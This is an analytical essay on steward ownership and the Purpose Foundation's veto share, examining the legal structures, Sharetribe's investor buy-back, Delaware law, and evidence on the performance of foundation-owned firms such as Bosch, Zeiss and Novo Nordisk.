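# The Purpose Foundation's steward-ownership model: self-governance, profits that serve a purpose, and the veto share

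## What is steward ownership, and what does the Purpose Foundation do?

Steward ownership is a way of owning a company in which control stays with people tied to the company's work, who may not sell that control, and profits serve the company's purpose instead of enriching those people. Its advocates call the people who hold the votes stewards. Bosch and Zeiss in Germany and Novo Nordisk in Denmark adopted versions of the arrangement long before the Purpose Foundation, a non-profit in Basel, coined the term "steward ownership" in 2015. The foundation has promoted the model since then, and in some companies it holds a special share with which it can block attempts to abandon the model.

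### What an ordinary share carries

An ordinary share combines voting rights and economic rights. Voting rights let the holder help choose the board and decide whether to sell or close the company. Economic rights entitle the holder to dividends and to part of the price if somebody buys the company. People acquire both together, by buying or inheriting shares. *Steward-ownership*, the Purpose Foundation's 2021 guide for lawyers, criticizes this arrangement because who runs a business depends on "blood or money", and neither has much to do with whether a person understands or cares about the business's purpose.

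Suppose a founder owns all 100 shares of a company that makes hearing aids. She sells 30 to an investment fund to pay for a new factory. When she dies, her two children inherit 35 shares each, and one of them, who needs the money, sells to the fund. The fund has now legally acquired 65 of the 100 votes. It can appoint a new board, which can drop the cheap models or sell the company to a competitor.

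Investors can change a company's aims without buying a majority from the heirs. Venture capital funds make money when they sell their shares, so they need an exit, either a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. In *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, Naveen Thomas (2022) gives the example of Etsy, which began in 2005 as an online market for handmade goods with an explicit social mission. It took tens of millions of dollars in venture capital and went public in 2015. Two years later, investors complained of poor sales growth. The board fired the chief executive and replaced him with a former eBay executive, and the company disbanded the team that looked after the mission. By September 2021, the share price had risen more than 2,100 percent since the new appointment, compared with 87 percent for the S&P 500 index.

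The change was thus a great success for Etsy's shareholders. Thomas reports the loss of the mission as the view of some observers, and one company cannot show how often this happens. But the case does show how it can happen. Shareholders elect the board, so once outside investors hold enough of the votes, the company follows its founder's intentions only as long as those investors allow it.

### The two principles

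Purpose's remedy is to separate the two sets of rights and put conditions on each. It states the conditions as two principles, "self-governance" and "profits serve purpose." In recent material, it also calls them "self-determination" and "purpose-orientation."

Self-governance concerns who can hold a company's voting rights. According to the Purpose Foundation's 2025 book *Steward Ownership*, a steward-owned company "cannot become an object of speculation", and people connected to the company and its mission always keep control. Stewards therefore may not sell their votes to the highest bidder or leave them to their children as property. When a steward's role ends, the votes pass to another steward or back to the company.

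Stewards may be insiders, such as managers and employees, or outsiders with a close tie to the business, such as advisers, representatives of customers or suppliers, and stewards from an earlier generation. In some companies each steward names a successor, and in others a committee does. A founder's daughter has no right to inherit the post, but she can become a steward if whoever makes the choice thinks she is the right person.

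The other principle is that profits are, in Purpose's words, "a means to an end, not an end in themselves". The company may reinvest them, use them to pay for capital, share them with stakeholders or give them to charity, but the stewards may not take them. In legal terms, Cools and Bueken (2025) write in *Steward Ownership and Other Hybrid Group Structures*, stewards may receive neither dividends nor liquidation proceeds, except as payment for services or assets.

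A steward can draw a salary. Founders and investors can earn a return, usually up to a limit, through non-voting shares. The company can even be sold in special cases, provided that nobody keeps the proceeds personally and they go to something compatible with the company's mission. Purpose's guide for lawyers gives two such cases, when the company is close to bankruptcy and when the buyer is another steward-owned company.

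Neither principle requires a company to do good in the world. Cools and Bueken note that each company defines its own purpose, which may be a social cause, a useful product or a decent way of treating staff. A company whose purpose is to make excellent ball bearings qualifies. Purpose's own examples, however, are mostly social and environmental businesses.

### The asset lock

The legal device behind the profit principle is the asset lock, a rule that stops a company from paying out its profits and assets to its owners or members. Manelli, Pek and colleagues, in *Beyond Ownership As Usual* (2025), define steward ownership by two features, the asset lock and the separation of voting rights from economic rights. Asset locks are older than the steward-ownership movement. British community interest companies must have one. Italian law requires a partial lock for cooperatives, which must put at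 least 30 percent of their net earnings into reserves that members cannot divide among themselves, even if they dissolve the cooperative.

Under the "capital lock" described in Purpose's 2025 book, the people who control a steward-owned company may earn a market-level reward for their work, but they cannot use the company's assets or value for private consumption.

A mission statement is much weaker than an asset lock. It records what the owners intend, and they can rewrite it. Etsy's, for example, changed from a promise to reimagine commerce to the phrase "keep commerce human". Even when it stays the same, a mission statement doesn't affect who receives the profits. An asset lock sets a rule for payments, and an outsider can check whether a payment follows it.

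The public benefit corporation, an American legal form for profit-making companies, falls somewhere between the two. In Delaware, the most popular state for it, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Thomas explains that directors must consider the benefit but need not put it first. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, and holders of 2 percent of the shares can sue if directors fail to balance these interests. In practice, companies face little pressure to comply. Thomas cites a study of benefit corporations in which only 8 percent had produced the legally required report.

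Shareholders of a public benefit corporation keep their votes and their full economic rights, and can sell to anyone at any price. Since 2020 Delaware has not required a two-thirds vote to turn such a company back into an ordinary one. The directors of a public benefit corporation must, however, consider people's welfare, which an asset lock does not require. A company can be a public benefit corporation and also have an asset lock, and the first American companies with Purpose's veto share were Delaware public benefit corporations.

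### Is the profit principle only rhetoric?

Thomas calls the second principle, that profits serve a purpose, "more rhetorical than effectual", because other companies also reinvest their profits, repay investors, share with stakeholders and donate. He finds self-governance more distinctive.

I think he would be right about the uses of profit if the list of permitted uses were the whole principle, because almost any spending fits under one of the four headings. For example, a company could spend all its profit on advertising and still comply.

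In an ordinary company, the people who vote on a dividend also collect it, with no upper limit. Thomas studied the charters of two American companies with a veto share, the clothing manufacturer Ziel and the artists' platform Creative Action Network, and found that their voting stock generally earns no dividends. In *Private Ordering in Social Enterprise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he adds that investors' dividends and buy-back payments stop at an overall cap. Under these charters, a steward who votes to squeeze customers to raise profits gains nothing as a holder of votes, and the investors who would gain have no ordinary vote.

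Purpose's wording has moved in the same direction. In 2021, Purpose stated the principle mainly as a list of uses. By 2025, it had added that owners cannot extract the company's value for their personal benefit, which is the part with legal force.

The separation of votes from profits is not as complete as the principle suggests, though, because one person may hold both kinds of share. When the Finnish software company Sharetribe converted in 2018, it split each share held by founders and early staff into one voting share and nine nonvoting shares with a capped return. Until the company has bought back the nonvoting shares, its founders have both votes and a limited financial interest in profits. Stewards can also receive money through salaries, and the "market-level" standard for these is loose.

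### Five legal forms

Steward ownership has no legal form of its own. Germany plans one, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV, roughly "company with locked assets"), and a Dutch working group has published a proposal. Meanwhile lawyers assemble the model from shares, foundations and trusts. Purpose's *Steward-Ownership* page lists five ways to do it:

- Double foundation: one entity holds the votes and a separate charitable entity holds the economic rights, as at Bosch.
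- Single foundation: one self-governing foundation holds all or most of the shares, as at Zeiss.
- Veto share: stewards hold about 99 percent of the votes, and an independent non-profit holds a share that can block a sale or a change to the steward-ownership rules, as at the search engine Ecosia.
- Perpetual purpose trust: an American trust that exists for a purpose instead of a person, and can run indefinitely, holds the company's shares, as at the organic wholesaler Organically Grown Company.
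- Employee ownership trust: a trust holds the shares on behalf of the staff, as at the British retailer John Lewis.

The labels for types of steward ownership are loose. Purpose classifies the outdoor clothing company Patagonia as a double foundation, but Manelli and colleagues describe a trust that holds all the voting stock, which is 2 percent of the total, and a non-profit that holds the other 98 percent. Purpose counts an employee ownership trust as steward ownership only if employees have limited access to the dividends, which would exclude many ordinary employee-owned firms.

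Most known cases of steward ownership involve foundations. Manelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,400 enterprise foundations in Denmark, which are foundations that have no owners and control a company. They put the number of steward-owned businesses in Germany at 200 or more, and of American companies under perpetual purpose trusts at 50 or more. But foundations are expensive and complicated to set up, and Purpose regards them as out of reach for start-ups and many medium-sized firms, so it proposed the veto share as a cheaper alternative.

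### Purpose and its companies

Adrian Hensen, Achim Hensen, Alexander Kühl and Armin Steuernagel founded Purpose in 2015. According to Purpose's *FAQs*, they had worked as entrepreneurs and in companies, and spent more than a year on research before they began helping firms convert to steward ownership. Purpose is a small group of organisations, with a staff of 27 according to the same page.

The central organisation is Purpose Stiftung, a Swiss foundation. Its registered purpose, reproduced on graph.swiss under *Armin Steuernagel*, includes taking stakes in companies and ensuring they follow the "Purpose rules". Under these rules, ownership stays tied to running the business, and returns remain a means to the company's purpose. The foundation and its non-profit German subsidiary, Purpose Foundation gGmbH, use donations to publish free research, guides and model documents. Purpose Consulting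 charges companies for advice on converting to steward ownership.

Two investment vehicles supply capital. Purpose Evergreen Capital finances established small and medium-sized businesses, often when a founder retires or earlier investors want to leave. Purpose reports that about 20 investors have put €30 million into it. It invests between €0.5 million and €5 million at a time, usually for 8 to 13 years, takes no voting rights and accepts a cap on its return. Purpose Ventures finances start-ups in Europe and the United States and manages about $20 million, according to the *FAQs*. It also takes no voting stock, and Purpose says that most of its investments have a return fixed in advance, so that the company can pay the fund off without being sold.

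One network therefore promotes steward ownership, advises companies on adopting it, finances them and enforces the arrangement. Steuernagel co-founded the foundation and both funds. Purpose Ventures invested in Sharetribe, for example, and the Purpose Foundation holds the company's veto share. These roles could conflict, because an investor wants Sharetribe to buy back the investor's shares on schedule, while the foundation might have to block the sale that would raise the cash fastest.

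Purpose has partly guarded against this. The funds have no votes and mostly limited returns, and the group reinvests its for-profit proceeds in steward ownership, according to Purpose's *Who we are* page. The foundation also holds a veto over every entity in the network. These rules make it hard for anyone to get rich by letting a company escape its commitments. But they don't provide an outside check, because the same foundation heads the network and holds the vetoes in client companies.

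Cools and Bueken caution against "blind optimistic trust" in such structures, which businesses have long used to save tax and to entrench the people in charge. Purpose also depends in part on money from the companies it is supposed to restrain, because it asks them to pay for the veto-share service according to what they can afford.

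## How does the veto share work, and what does it leave unprotected?

The veto share is Purpose's cheaper alternative to a foundation. It adapts the golden share, which the British government used in the privatizations of the 1980s. According to the Purpose Foundation's guide for lawyers, the government sold well-known state companies but kept shares with special veto rights so that it could still protect the public interest. Purpose's veto share protects the company's ownership rules.

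### Who holds which shares

The company divides its shares into classes:

| Share | Votes | Money | Typical holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward share | 99 to 100 percent of the total | None | Managers, employees, others tied to the company |
| Investor share | None on ordinary matters | Capped dividends, or a buy-back at a price fixed in advance | Funds, small investors, charities |
| Founder share | None | Capped | Founders and early staff |
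| Veto share | 1 percent or less, or only a right of veto | None | The Purpose Foundation or a similar body |

A departing steward gives up her share at nominal value, the token sum printed on it. Purpose calls this "naked in − naked out". Inheritance law would normally pass the share to her heirs, so the guide suggests giving the company an option to buy it or a right to cancel it. Thomas studied the charters of two American companies, Ziel and Creative Action Network. Both must buy back a voting share at par value, usually a fraction of a cent, if its holder stops being an insider or tries to sell to an outsider.

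Investor and founder shares are optional. Founder shares make up for years of low pay, and the guide treats a cap on them as essential, because founders usually hold votes as well.

Under the Delaware charters, investors have no ordinary votes but can still block certain exceptional steps, such as a merger, a public offering or a deal between the company and its insiders.

Some countries don't allow companies to separate voting rights fully from economic rights. The guide lists Italy, Brazil and Chile as barring shares without economic rights, and Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, where Purpose is based, as barring shares without votes. Lawyers in these countries reduce the unwanted right to a minimum and add special-majority requirements.

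### What the veto covers

The Delaware charters let the veto holder block a sale or liquidation of the company or its assets. The holder can also block charter amendments that change the stated public benefit, alter the rights of any class of share, give votes to outsiders or give dividends to voting stock. Without the veto over amendments, stewards with 99 percent of the votes could rewrite the charter and pay themselves dividends.

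The stated purpose may be less secure in other companies. Juho Makkonen (2020), chief executive of Sharetribe, which sells software for building online marketplaces, reports in *On what matters* that the company's purpose under its articles is "to democratize platform ownership". According to a Resilience article, holders of two-thirds of the shares can change that wording. Purpose's *Sharetribe Oy Case Study* says instead that any change to the articles needs the approval of every voting share, which would explain how the foundation can have a veto with only 0.01 percent of the votes. Even with this veto, the foundation's job is to stop changes that undermine steward ownership, and adopting a less ambitious or more lucrative purpose might not do that.

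The veto holder has no say in daily business, including prices, suppliers, hiring and strategy. Purpose considers this an advantage because it leaves the company "complete entrepreneurial freedom".

Purpose accepts a sale to another steward-owned company, but Thomas points out that this seems to conflict with the foundation's apparent duty to veto any sale. A veto without exceptions is easy to check, but it would block even a sale that would rescue the company. If there are exceptions, somebody has to decide when they apply, and the company has to trust that person's judgment.

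### Why the rules belong in the articles

The articles of association (in America, the charter) are the company's constitution. Shareholders could instead put the same promises into a contract among themselves. According to Purpose's guide, this can be weaker because the law often limits how long such a contract lasts, and breaking it may lead only to damages.

Suppose the stewards promise the foundation by contract never to sell, and then accept €50 million from a competitor. If the foundation sues, it might receive almost nothing, because it has no right to dividends or sale proceeds and so has lost almost no money. The competitor keeps the company. If the articles instead require the foundation's consent to a sale, the stewards cannot validly approve one without it.

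Sharetribe's promise to buy out its investors, by contrast, is in a shareholder agreement. That matters less, because the company owes the investors money, and damages can compensate them if it doesn't pay.

### Sharetribe's buy-back

*Steward Ownership made us coherent* (Kazanjian, 2025) describes how Sharetribe came to steward-ownership. In 2017 the company was short of cash, and its venture investors wanted it to sell to large retailers. The founders agreed that this would probably earn more, but they didn't want to run that kind of business. Years later they acknowledged that the investors had been right about the money.

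In April 2018, Sharetribe raised €1.12 million by selling 56,120 non-voting shares at €20 each. Purpose Ventures bought 10,000 of them. The shares pay no dividends, but the company promised to use 40 percent of its annual profits to buy them back at €100 each, and aimed to finish within ten years.

On a profit of €500,000, €200,000 goes to investors, enough to buy back 2,000 shares at the full price. Buying back all 56,120 would cost €5.6 million and require about €14 million in cumulative profit.

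The company pays in stages. Each 2018 investor first gets back the original €20 per share, so the first €200,000 would cover 10,000 shares. The remaining €80 per share comes later, and only then can founders and early staff start to redeem their own shares, with 10 percent of profits. Their portion rises to 40 percent once all the investors' shares are redeemed. The founders, who held most of the votes in 2018, thus put themselves among the last to be paid.

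A fivefold return is about 17.5 percent a year if the money arrives after 10 years, and about 11 percent if it arrives after 15. The early €20 improves these figures slightly. Since the price stays at €100 however long investors wait, delay lowers their annual return without raising what the company owes. The agreement therefore penalizes lateness: after 10 years, Sharetribe must redeem the remaining shares from its free cash, refinance, or spend all its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization on redemption until it has finished.

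Progress in redeeming investors' shares has probably been slow. Sharetribe had its first profitable year in 2021. In *Sharetribe becomes a democratically governed company*, Makkonen (October 2025) reported a profit margin above 10 percent and a second year of roughly 30 percent revenue growth. He was "confident" that investors would receive their promised returns, but did not say how many shares had been redeemed.

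Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Sharetribe* gives the company's size as $2.7 million a year. If that is revenue, a 10 percent margin would yield $270,000 of profit a year, and investors would get 40 percent of it, or $108,000. If revenue and margin were both twice as high, investors would get $432,000 a year, and paying them off would still take more than a decade. Sharetribe is therefore unlikely to meet its 2028 target from that share of profits alone, and when investors get their money will probably depend on the penalty clause.

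### Would the structure survive in court?

When Thomas wrote in 2022, Ziel and Creative Action Network were the only American companies with a veto share of this kind, and no court had tested the model. He therefore compared each part of it with existing Delaware law.

He found that separating votes from profits was safe. Delaware law expressly allows shares without votes, and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold only non-voting shares to the public in 2017.

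The veto itself also looks lawful. The American cases on golden shares concern lenders who took a veto over a borrower's bankruptcy filing, and federal courts have struck down some of those vetoes because a company may not sign away its right to file. Thomas finds no comparable right to sell a company or amend its charter, so the veto should hold as long as it doesn't extend to bankruptcy. The veto holder therefore cannot keep a failing company out of bankruptcy court.

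He is less sure about the ban on selling voting shares to outsiders. Delaware law requires such a restriction to be reasonable for achieving a legitimate corporate purpose. In *Tracey v. Franklin* (1949), the state's Supreme Court threw out restrictions that only kept ownership in the same hands. Judges have been more lenient since a 1967 statute, but they still cite the older cases. A company could argue that the ban protects its social mission, but a judge might accept that aim and still find a permanent ban excessive.

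Forced redemption at par has a similar problem. A Delaware company may not buy back its stock mainly to keep its managers in control, even at a fair price, and the redemption rule is largely meant to keep control with insiders. But few buyers would pay for a share that the company can immediately redeem for a fraction of a cent, so the rule may deter sales even if it is never tested in court.

Thomas's solution is a right of first refusal, which lets the company match any outside offer. Courts routinely accept such clauses, but if an outsider offers $1 million for a block of voting shares, the company must pay the same amount to block the sale, and the departing steward profits from votes that were not supposed to be for sale. The safer clause would therefore give up part of the self-governance principle.

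### What stewards can still do

Even if every clause is valid, Thomas sees five weaknesses. The most basic is that nobody has to pursue the mission. Ziel's stated public benefit is to support fair trade and sustainable clothing production, but its managers could switch to a cheaper, dirtier supplier without amending the charter or asking the veto holder. Shareholders could sue, but the stated benefit is vague and lawsuits are expensive.

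Purpose argues that stewards have little reason to betray the mission for profits they cannot take. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about greed, but managers also abandon missions for other reasons. In a recession, for example, they might drop expensive materials to avoid laying people off.

Another danger is that bad stewards stay in their jobs, because investors cannot vote them out and nobody can buy the company without their consent. Thomas draws on research into companies whose founders hold extra votes, which finds that the drawbacks of this arrangement tend to grow over time while the benefits shrink. Purpose relies on succession rules, and in some companies a workers' council can reject a steward's chosen successor.

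Sharetribe's experience supports Thomas. Makkonen writes that after 2018 he and his co-founder Antti Virolainen held most of the voting shares and were "effectively in a dictatorial position". They gave up this control in June 2025. Anyone with two years at the company can now train as a steward and receive one vote, and nobody can hold more than one. Nineteen of the 21 team members did so. A majority of stewards can ask the chief executive to leave. The founders made this change voluntarily, seven years after the conversion, and the veto share would not have stopped them from keeping control.

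Stewards can also enrich themselves through pay. A Delaware court normally makes directors prove that the salaries they award themselves are entirely fair to the company, but it applies a much more lenient test if a majority of disinterested voting shareholders approves. In a company with a veto share, only insiders vote, so directors can approve one another's pay. Kazanjian reports that Purpose's representatives told Sharetribe to write a salary cap, set at industry rates, into its legal documents. But the veto in the Delaware charters does not cover pay, so a company without such a cap has little protection.

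For investors, the remaining weakness is low returns. Ziel's founder, Marleen Vogelaar, had co-founded the 3D-printing company Shapeways, which raised nearly $50 million from investors including leading venture firms. She still struggled to finance Ziel, because investors disliked having no votes and worried about their returns. Thomas could find only three investors who had joined in about five years. He suggests that many investors would do better with a secured loan, which also has a limited return but is backed by collateral and repaid before shareholders if the company fails.

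Sharetribe found money more easily, but outside the ordinary venture market. It sold most of the shares through crowdfunding and about 18 percent to Purpose's own fund, and a Finnish government agency lent it another €929,000. A company can raise a million euros from sympathetic people this way, but one that needs a hundred million would have a much harder time.

### Who checks the veto holder?

The fifth weakness Thomas identifies is dependence on the body that holds the veto share. That body could dissolve, change its policies or raise its fees once a company has no alternative. If it no longer qualifies to hold the share and no other body does, the company may have to redeem the share, which would end the veto-share structure.

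The Purpose Foundation has no owners who could sell it, and it describes three checks on its conduct. A three-person Foundation Board, made up of Armin Steuernagel, Anna Bonan and Daniel Häni, runs the foundation. The companies under the foundation's veto elect an Entrepreneurs' Council, which must approve the election and re-election of board members and any change to the foundation's articles or its steward-ownership principles. The state authority for foundations supervises the board.

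The council protects companies from a board that wants to change the rules after they have signed up. It is less suited to keeping the board strict, because its members represent the businesses the board polices. They cannot order the board to approve a sale, but they can refuse to re-elect a board member who blocked one. State supervisors are more independent, but they oversee the foundation, not the companies.

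The companies' fees create a similar problem. They help pay for Purpose to check every invitation to a shareholder meeting, every shareholder resolution and the annual accounts. When companies pay only what they can afford, Purpose may have too little money to check properly, or may not want to upset a company that pays well. This seems more likely than the danger Thomas worries about, a monopolist that charges too much.

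Outsiders have little evidence for judging the foundation's work as a veto holder. Its account of the model gives no total number of veto shares and mentions no case in which it used one, or in which a company failed or left. Its 2021 guide named nine companies as examples. Purpose advertises more than 300 companies, but that figure includes every business it has worked with directly, even those that chose other structures. The foundation also doesn't produce traditional impact reports. If a veto has never been used, that could mean it works well, because stewards don't propose sales they expect the foundation to block, or that it is untested, because no one has yet made a tempting enough offer.

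Part of Thomas's concern about changing policies has already come true. Purpose now lists the veto share as available only in Germany and Switzerland, although the foundation describes itself as holding veto shares worldwide. A new American company copying Ziel would apparently have to find someone else to hold its veto share.

### Thomas's repairs

Thomas proposes three changes, all possible under existing Delaware law. One is to write measurable targets into the charter and bylaws, such as the amount of biodegradable material in a manufacturer's products. If an independent expert finds that the company has missed them, investors could demand faster redemption or vote in the next board election. The effect of their votes depends on how many shares each side holds. Investors with 2 million voting shares would lose to founders with 10 million, but would win if the company issued the founders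 only 1 million.

This would give someone outside management a reason to watch the mission. But it would also give investors waiting for a fixed payment a reason to want the company to miss its targets, because they would then be paid sooner. They might also vote for whichever directors promised to pay them fastest. Thomas would limit the candidates, for example to people chosen by a workers' council. That would help with the voting problem, but investors would still benefit from missed targets.

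A simpler change is to add executive pay to the list of decisions that need investors' consent. This directly addresses the problem of insiders approving one another's salaries and leaves stewards free to run the rest of the business. The charters already give investors a say over several larger decisions, though Purpose's supporters may dislike giving them any new power.

The last proposal replaces the foundation with a voting trust. A founder would receive the veto share and permanently hand its vote to a trustee, with instructions to reject every sale and every forbidden amendment. Any shareholder could ask a Delaware court to enforce those instructions. The company would no longer depend on one Swiss foundation, but its own board would choose the replacement for any trustee who died or resigned. The trustee would also have no discretion, and so would have to reject even a sale that could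 save the company from bankruptcy.

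## Do Bosch, Zeiss and Novo Nordisk show that the model works?

The Purpose Foundation's guide for lawyers calls steward ownership "time-tested and proven to work" and names Bosch, Zeiss and Novo Nordisk among its examples. These companies show that a business can compete for decades when nobody can buy control of it. They are weaker evidence for the veto share, because none of them uses one, and Bosch and Novo Nordisk also pay dividends to private shareholders.

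### Who holds the votes and who gets the money

At Bosch, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, holds about 94 percent of the capital but has no votes. A trustee partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has 93 percent of the votes and practically no claim on the profits. Its partners include current and former Bosch managers. The Bosch family holds most of the remaining shares, which carry votes and pay dividends.

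Purpose presents Bosch's structure as a standard way to separate power from money, but tax rules are a likely reason for it. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, explains that Bosch's home state, Baden-Württemberg, grants tax exemption only to foundations that stay out of managing their companies. The car-parts maker Mahle has a similar structure.

Zeiss has a simpler structure. According to *Steward Ownership*, on the website Impact Terms, the Carl Zeiss Foundation is the sole owner, the company's constitution rules out a sale, and profits are either reinvested or donated. Schröder and Thomsen (2025) add in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* that the foundation shares surplus with employees.

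Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a listed company. Novo Holdings, an investment company wholly owned by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, controls it. Novo Holdings has 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3 percent of the votes, according to its *Annual Results 2025*. Its share of the votes is larger because it owns all the A shares, each of which carries ten times as many votes as a B share, the kind the public can buy.

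| Company | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Trustee partnership 93%, family most of the rest | Charitable foundation about 94%, family most of the rest |
| Zeiss | Carl Zeiss Foundation 100% | Carl Zeiss Foundation 100% |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Holdings 77.3%, other shareholders 22.7% | Novo Holdings 28.1%, other shareholders 71.9% |

The Purpose Foundation's website lists Novo Nordisk as a company whose foundation holds all the voting and economic rights. Novo Holdings' figures contradict this.

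### How well they fit the two principles

Zeiss fits best, since one foundation has all the votes and no private shareholder receives any of the profits. Bosch mostly fits. The family's votes are inherited property, which self-governance is supposed to rule out, but they are too few to decide anything alone.

Novo Nordisk only partly satisfies the first principle, self-governance. Anyone can buy B shares, which carry votes, though never enough to outvote the foundation. The company departs much further from the second principle, that profits serve a purpose. It returned DKK 306 billion to shareholders from 2020 to 2025. If that money was divided in proportion to the 2025 shareholdings, outside investors received about DKK 220 billion. Their earnings have no cap, whereas Sharetribe's investors can earn at most five times their money. The people who control Novo Nordisk don't collect the dividends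 personally, so the asset lock applies only to the foundation's part of the profits.

All three companies restrict the controlling owner itself rather than rely on an outside veto holder. Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model* explains that the foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares, and Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* adds that the foundation must keep control.

In Denmark, a government agency called the Foundation Authority enforces such rules. According to Thomsen, a foundation needs the authority's approval to change its charter or to make any extraordinary business decision that might endanger its purpose. The authority can demand information and send in an auditor. It can also replace the board, but rarely does. It cannot interfere in ordinary business decisions. The Purpose Foundation has a similar job in companies with a veto share, but it cannot remove the people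 in charge.

### Where "six times more likely to survive" comes from

Purpose's guide also claims that a company of this kind is "six times more likely" than a conventional one to last forty years. It cites a 2004 article by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose and a 2017 book by Thomsen, a Copenhagen Business School professor who has co-written much of the research on enterprise foundations.

The 2004 article cannot be the source of the forty-year survival rate. According to Thomsen's own summary, it examined the financial performance of 171 companies listed in Copenhagen over only four years, from 1996 to 1999, and 20 of them had a foundation as majority owner.

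The ratio does appear in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 working paper by Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, which estimates that 60 percent of foundation-owned Danish companies live past the age of 40, compared with 10 percent of other companies. Purpose's number may have come from this paper, perhaps by way of the 2017 book. But the paper is an unfinished draft, with letters in place of some of its sample sizes.

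The advantage is half as large in the published version, *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), which puts survival past 40 years at 30 percent for foundation-owned companies and 10 percent for others. On this evidence, Purpose should say that foundation-owned companies are three times as likely to survive that long. The paper compares 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish limited companies from 2003 to 2012, excluding financial firms and very small ones.

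The forty-year survival figure is an estimate, since nobody followed these companies for that long. The researchers observed companies of different ages over ten years, estimated what share disappears at each age, and combined the estimates into a survival curve. Over forty years, a threefold gap in survival can come from a yearly risk that is less than twice as high. If 3 percent of companies disappeared every year, about 30 percent would be left after forty years, and if 5.6 percent disappeared, about 10 percent would be left.

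The study also counts a healthy company as a non-survivor if it merges into its buyer and loses its separate registration. Many foundations' charters discourage or forbid a sale, so their companies should score well on this measure even if they are no better at business. Staying independent is a benefit for a founder who wants that, but it doesn't mean the company is more resilient.

The foundation-owned companies were also much larger than the companies they were compared with, averaging 817 employees to the others' 38. When Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with family firms, accounting for size and profitability, they found no significant difference in how often companies closed or merged. A founder deciding whether to leave her company to a foundation or to her children therefore can't infer much from the threefold figure.

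Nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, helped pay for the research. The article left this out, and a later *Corrigendum* added it, along with a statement that the grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom. The published result is less favorable to foundations than the draft, so there is no obvious sign that the money influenced it.

### Profits and growth

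Most studies have found that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others, which is better than standard economic theory predicts. In theory, they should do badly because the foundation's directors don't get the profits, nobody can take the company over, and the foundation may refuse to issue new shares for fear of losing control.

In his review of the older Danish work, Thomsen found no significant difference in return on assets, return on equity or sales growth between foundation-owned and other companies among the 300 largest in Denmark from 1982 to 1992. A later study of all Danish foundation-owned companies, from 2000 to 2012, found lower returns on assets and slower sales growth, at 4.8 percent a year compared with 6.7 percent for other companies. But large foundation-owned companies earned more than other large companies, while small ones earned less than other small companies.

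The German results are less favourable:

- Herrmann and Franke (2002) found somewhat higher profitability, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for other variables.
- Draheim and Franke (2014) found a significantly lower return on equity than in companies of similar size in the same industry. Return on assets was also lower, but not significantly. Thomsen suggests that the companies employ more people and borrow less, and low borrowing tends to reduce the return on equity.
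- Achleitner and colleagues (2017) studied 52 announcements that a foundation was changing its stake in a listed company. Share prices rose when foundations reduced their stakes, and didn't fall significantly when they increased them.

The share-price study suggests that investors expect foundation control to cost them some money. But the study measures what is good for shareholders, and investors would react the same way to a foundation that protects jobs or research at shareholders' expense.

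The newest and most favourable evidence comes from Schröder and Thomsen, who matched listed foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. Their data covered 296 companies in total from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, and the stock market valued them more highly relative to their assets.

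They also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies were more profitable than listed ones. Hansmann and Thomsen had found, in Danish and Swedish data from 2003 to 2009, that listed foundation-owned companies outperformed their peers and unlisted ones underperformed. The studies use different samples and comparison groups, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

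### Research, pay and jobs

Purpose also claims that steward-owned companies innovate more and treat employees better. Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies account for about 5 percent of Danish employment but half of Danish research and development. A few big companies in research-heavy industries, above all Novo Nordisk, probably explain much of the difference.

In the 2018 survival study, Thomsen and colleagues scored companies on long-term investment, using capital spending, the life of their assets and whether they reported any research costs. Foundation-owned companies scored better than the average Danish company, about as well as family firms and worse than other large companies. The research measure was crude because it left out how much each company spent.

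Thomsen's review cites a 2017 study he wrote with Christa Børsting, which found that foundation-owned companies paid well and fired people less often. The 2018 study found no significant difference on an index of wage growth, hiring and downsizing. Both findings could be right, because a company that already pays well doesn't have to raise wages faster than others.

Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs during the financial crisis, but the estimates were statistically weak. There is stronger evidence about the companies' broader conduct. In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, Copenhagen Business School summarizes another study by the same researchers, which found higher environmental and social ratings among listed foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2020.

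### Did the foundation cause the success?

A founder usually gives a company to a foundation late in life, when the business is well established. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that the typical company is about 30 years old at that point. Companies that fail after five years don't last long enough to become foundation-owned, but they count in the comparison group, so the comparison of survival rates favors foundation-owned companies.

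The researchers acknowledge this and compare survival at later ages. Of 100 ordinary companies alive at 30, 20 survive to 60, compared with 70 of 100 foundation-owned companies. This helps but doesn't solve the problem, because some foundations receive their company when it is 40 or older, and it had to survive until then to join the group. Founders who care about the long term may also run their companies cautiously before any foundation exists.

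Schröder and Thomsen argue that selection can't explain the higher profits. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can predict profits that far ahead. Unusually high profits also tend to fade within about five years. These are reasonable points about the founder's choice, but selection can also happen later, because the sample includes only listed companies that foundations still controlled. It leaves out a foundation whose company collapsed in 1985 or that sold its shares in 1995. The 44-year average is partly a result of leaving out such cases.

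A better test is to compare companies before and after they change owners. Kuhn and Thomsen did this in 2015 with Danish companies that switched to foundation ownership and similar companies that did not. They found no significant effect on performance. For a founder considering the change, this suggests that a foundation neither ruins a good business nor improves it much. It also fits the view that the big foundation-owned companies were already good businesses.

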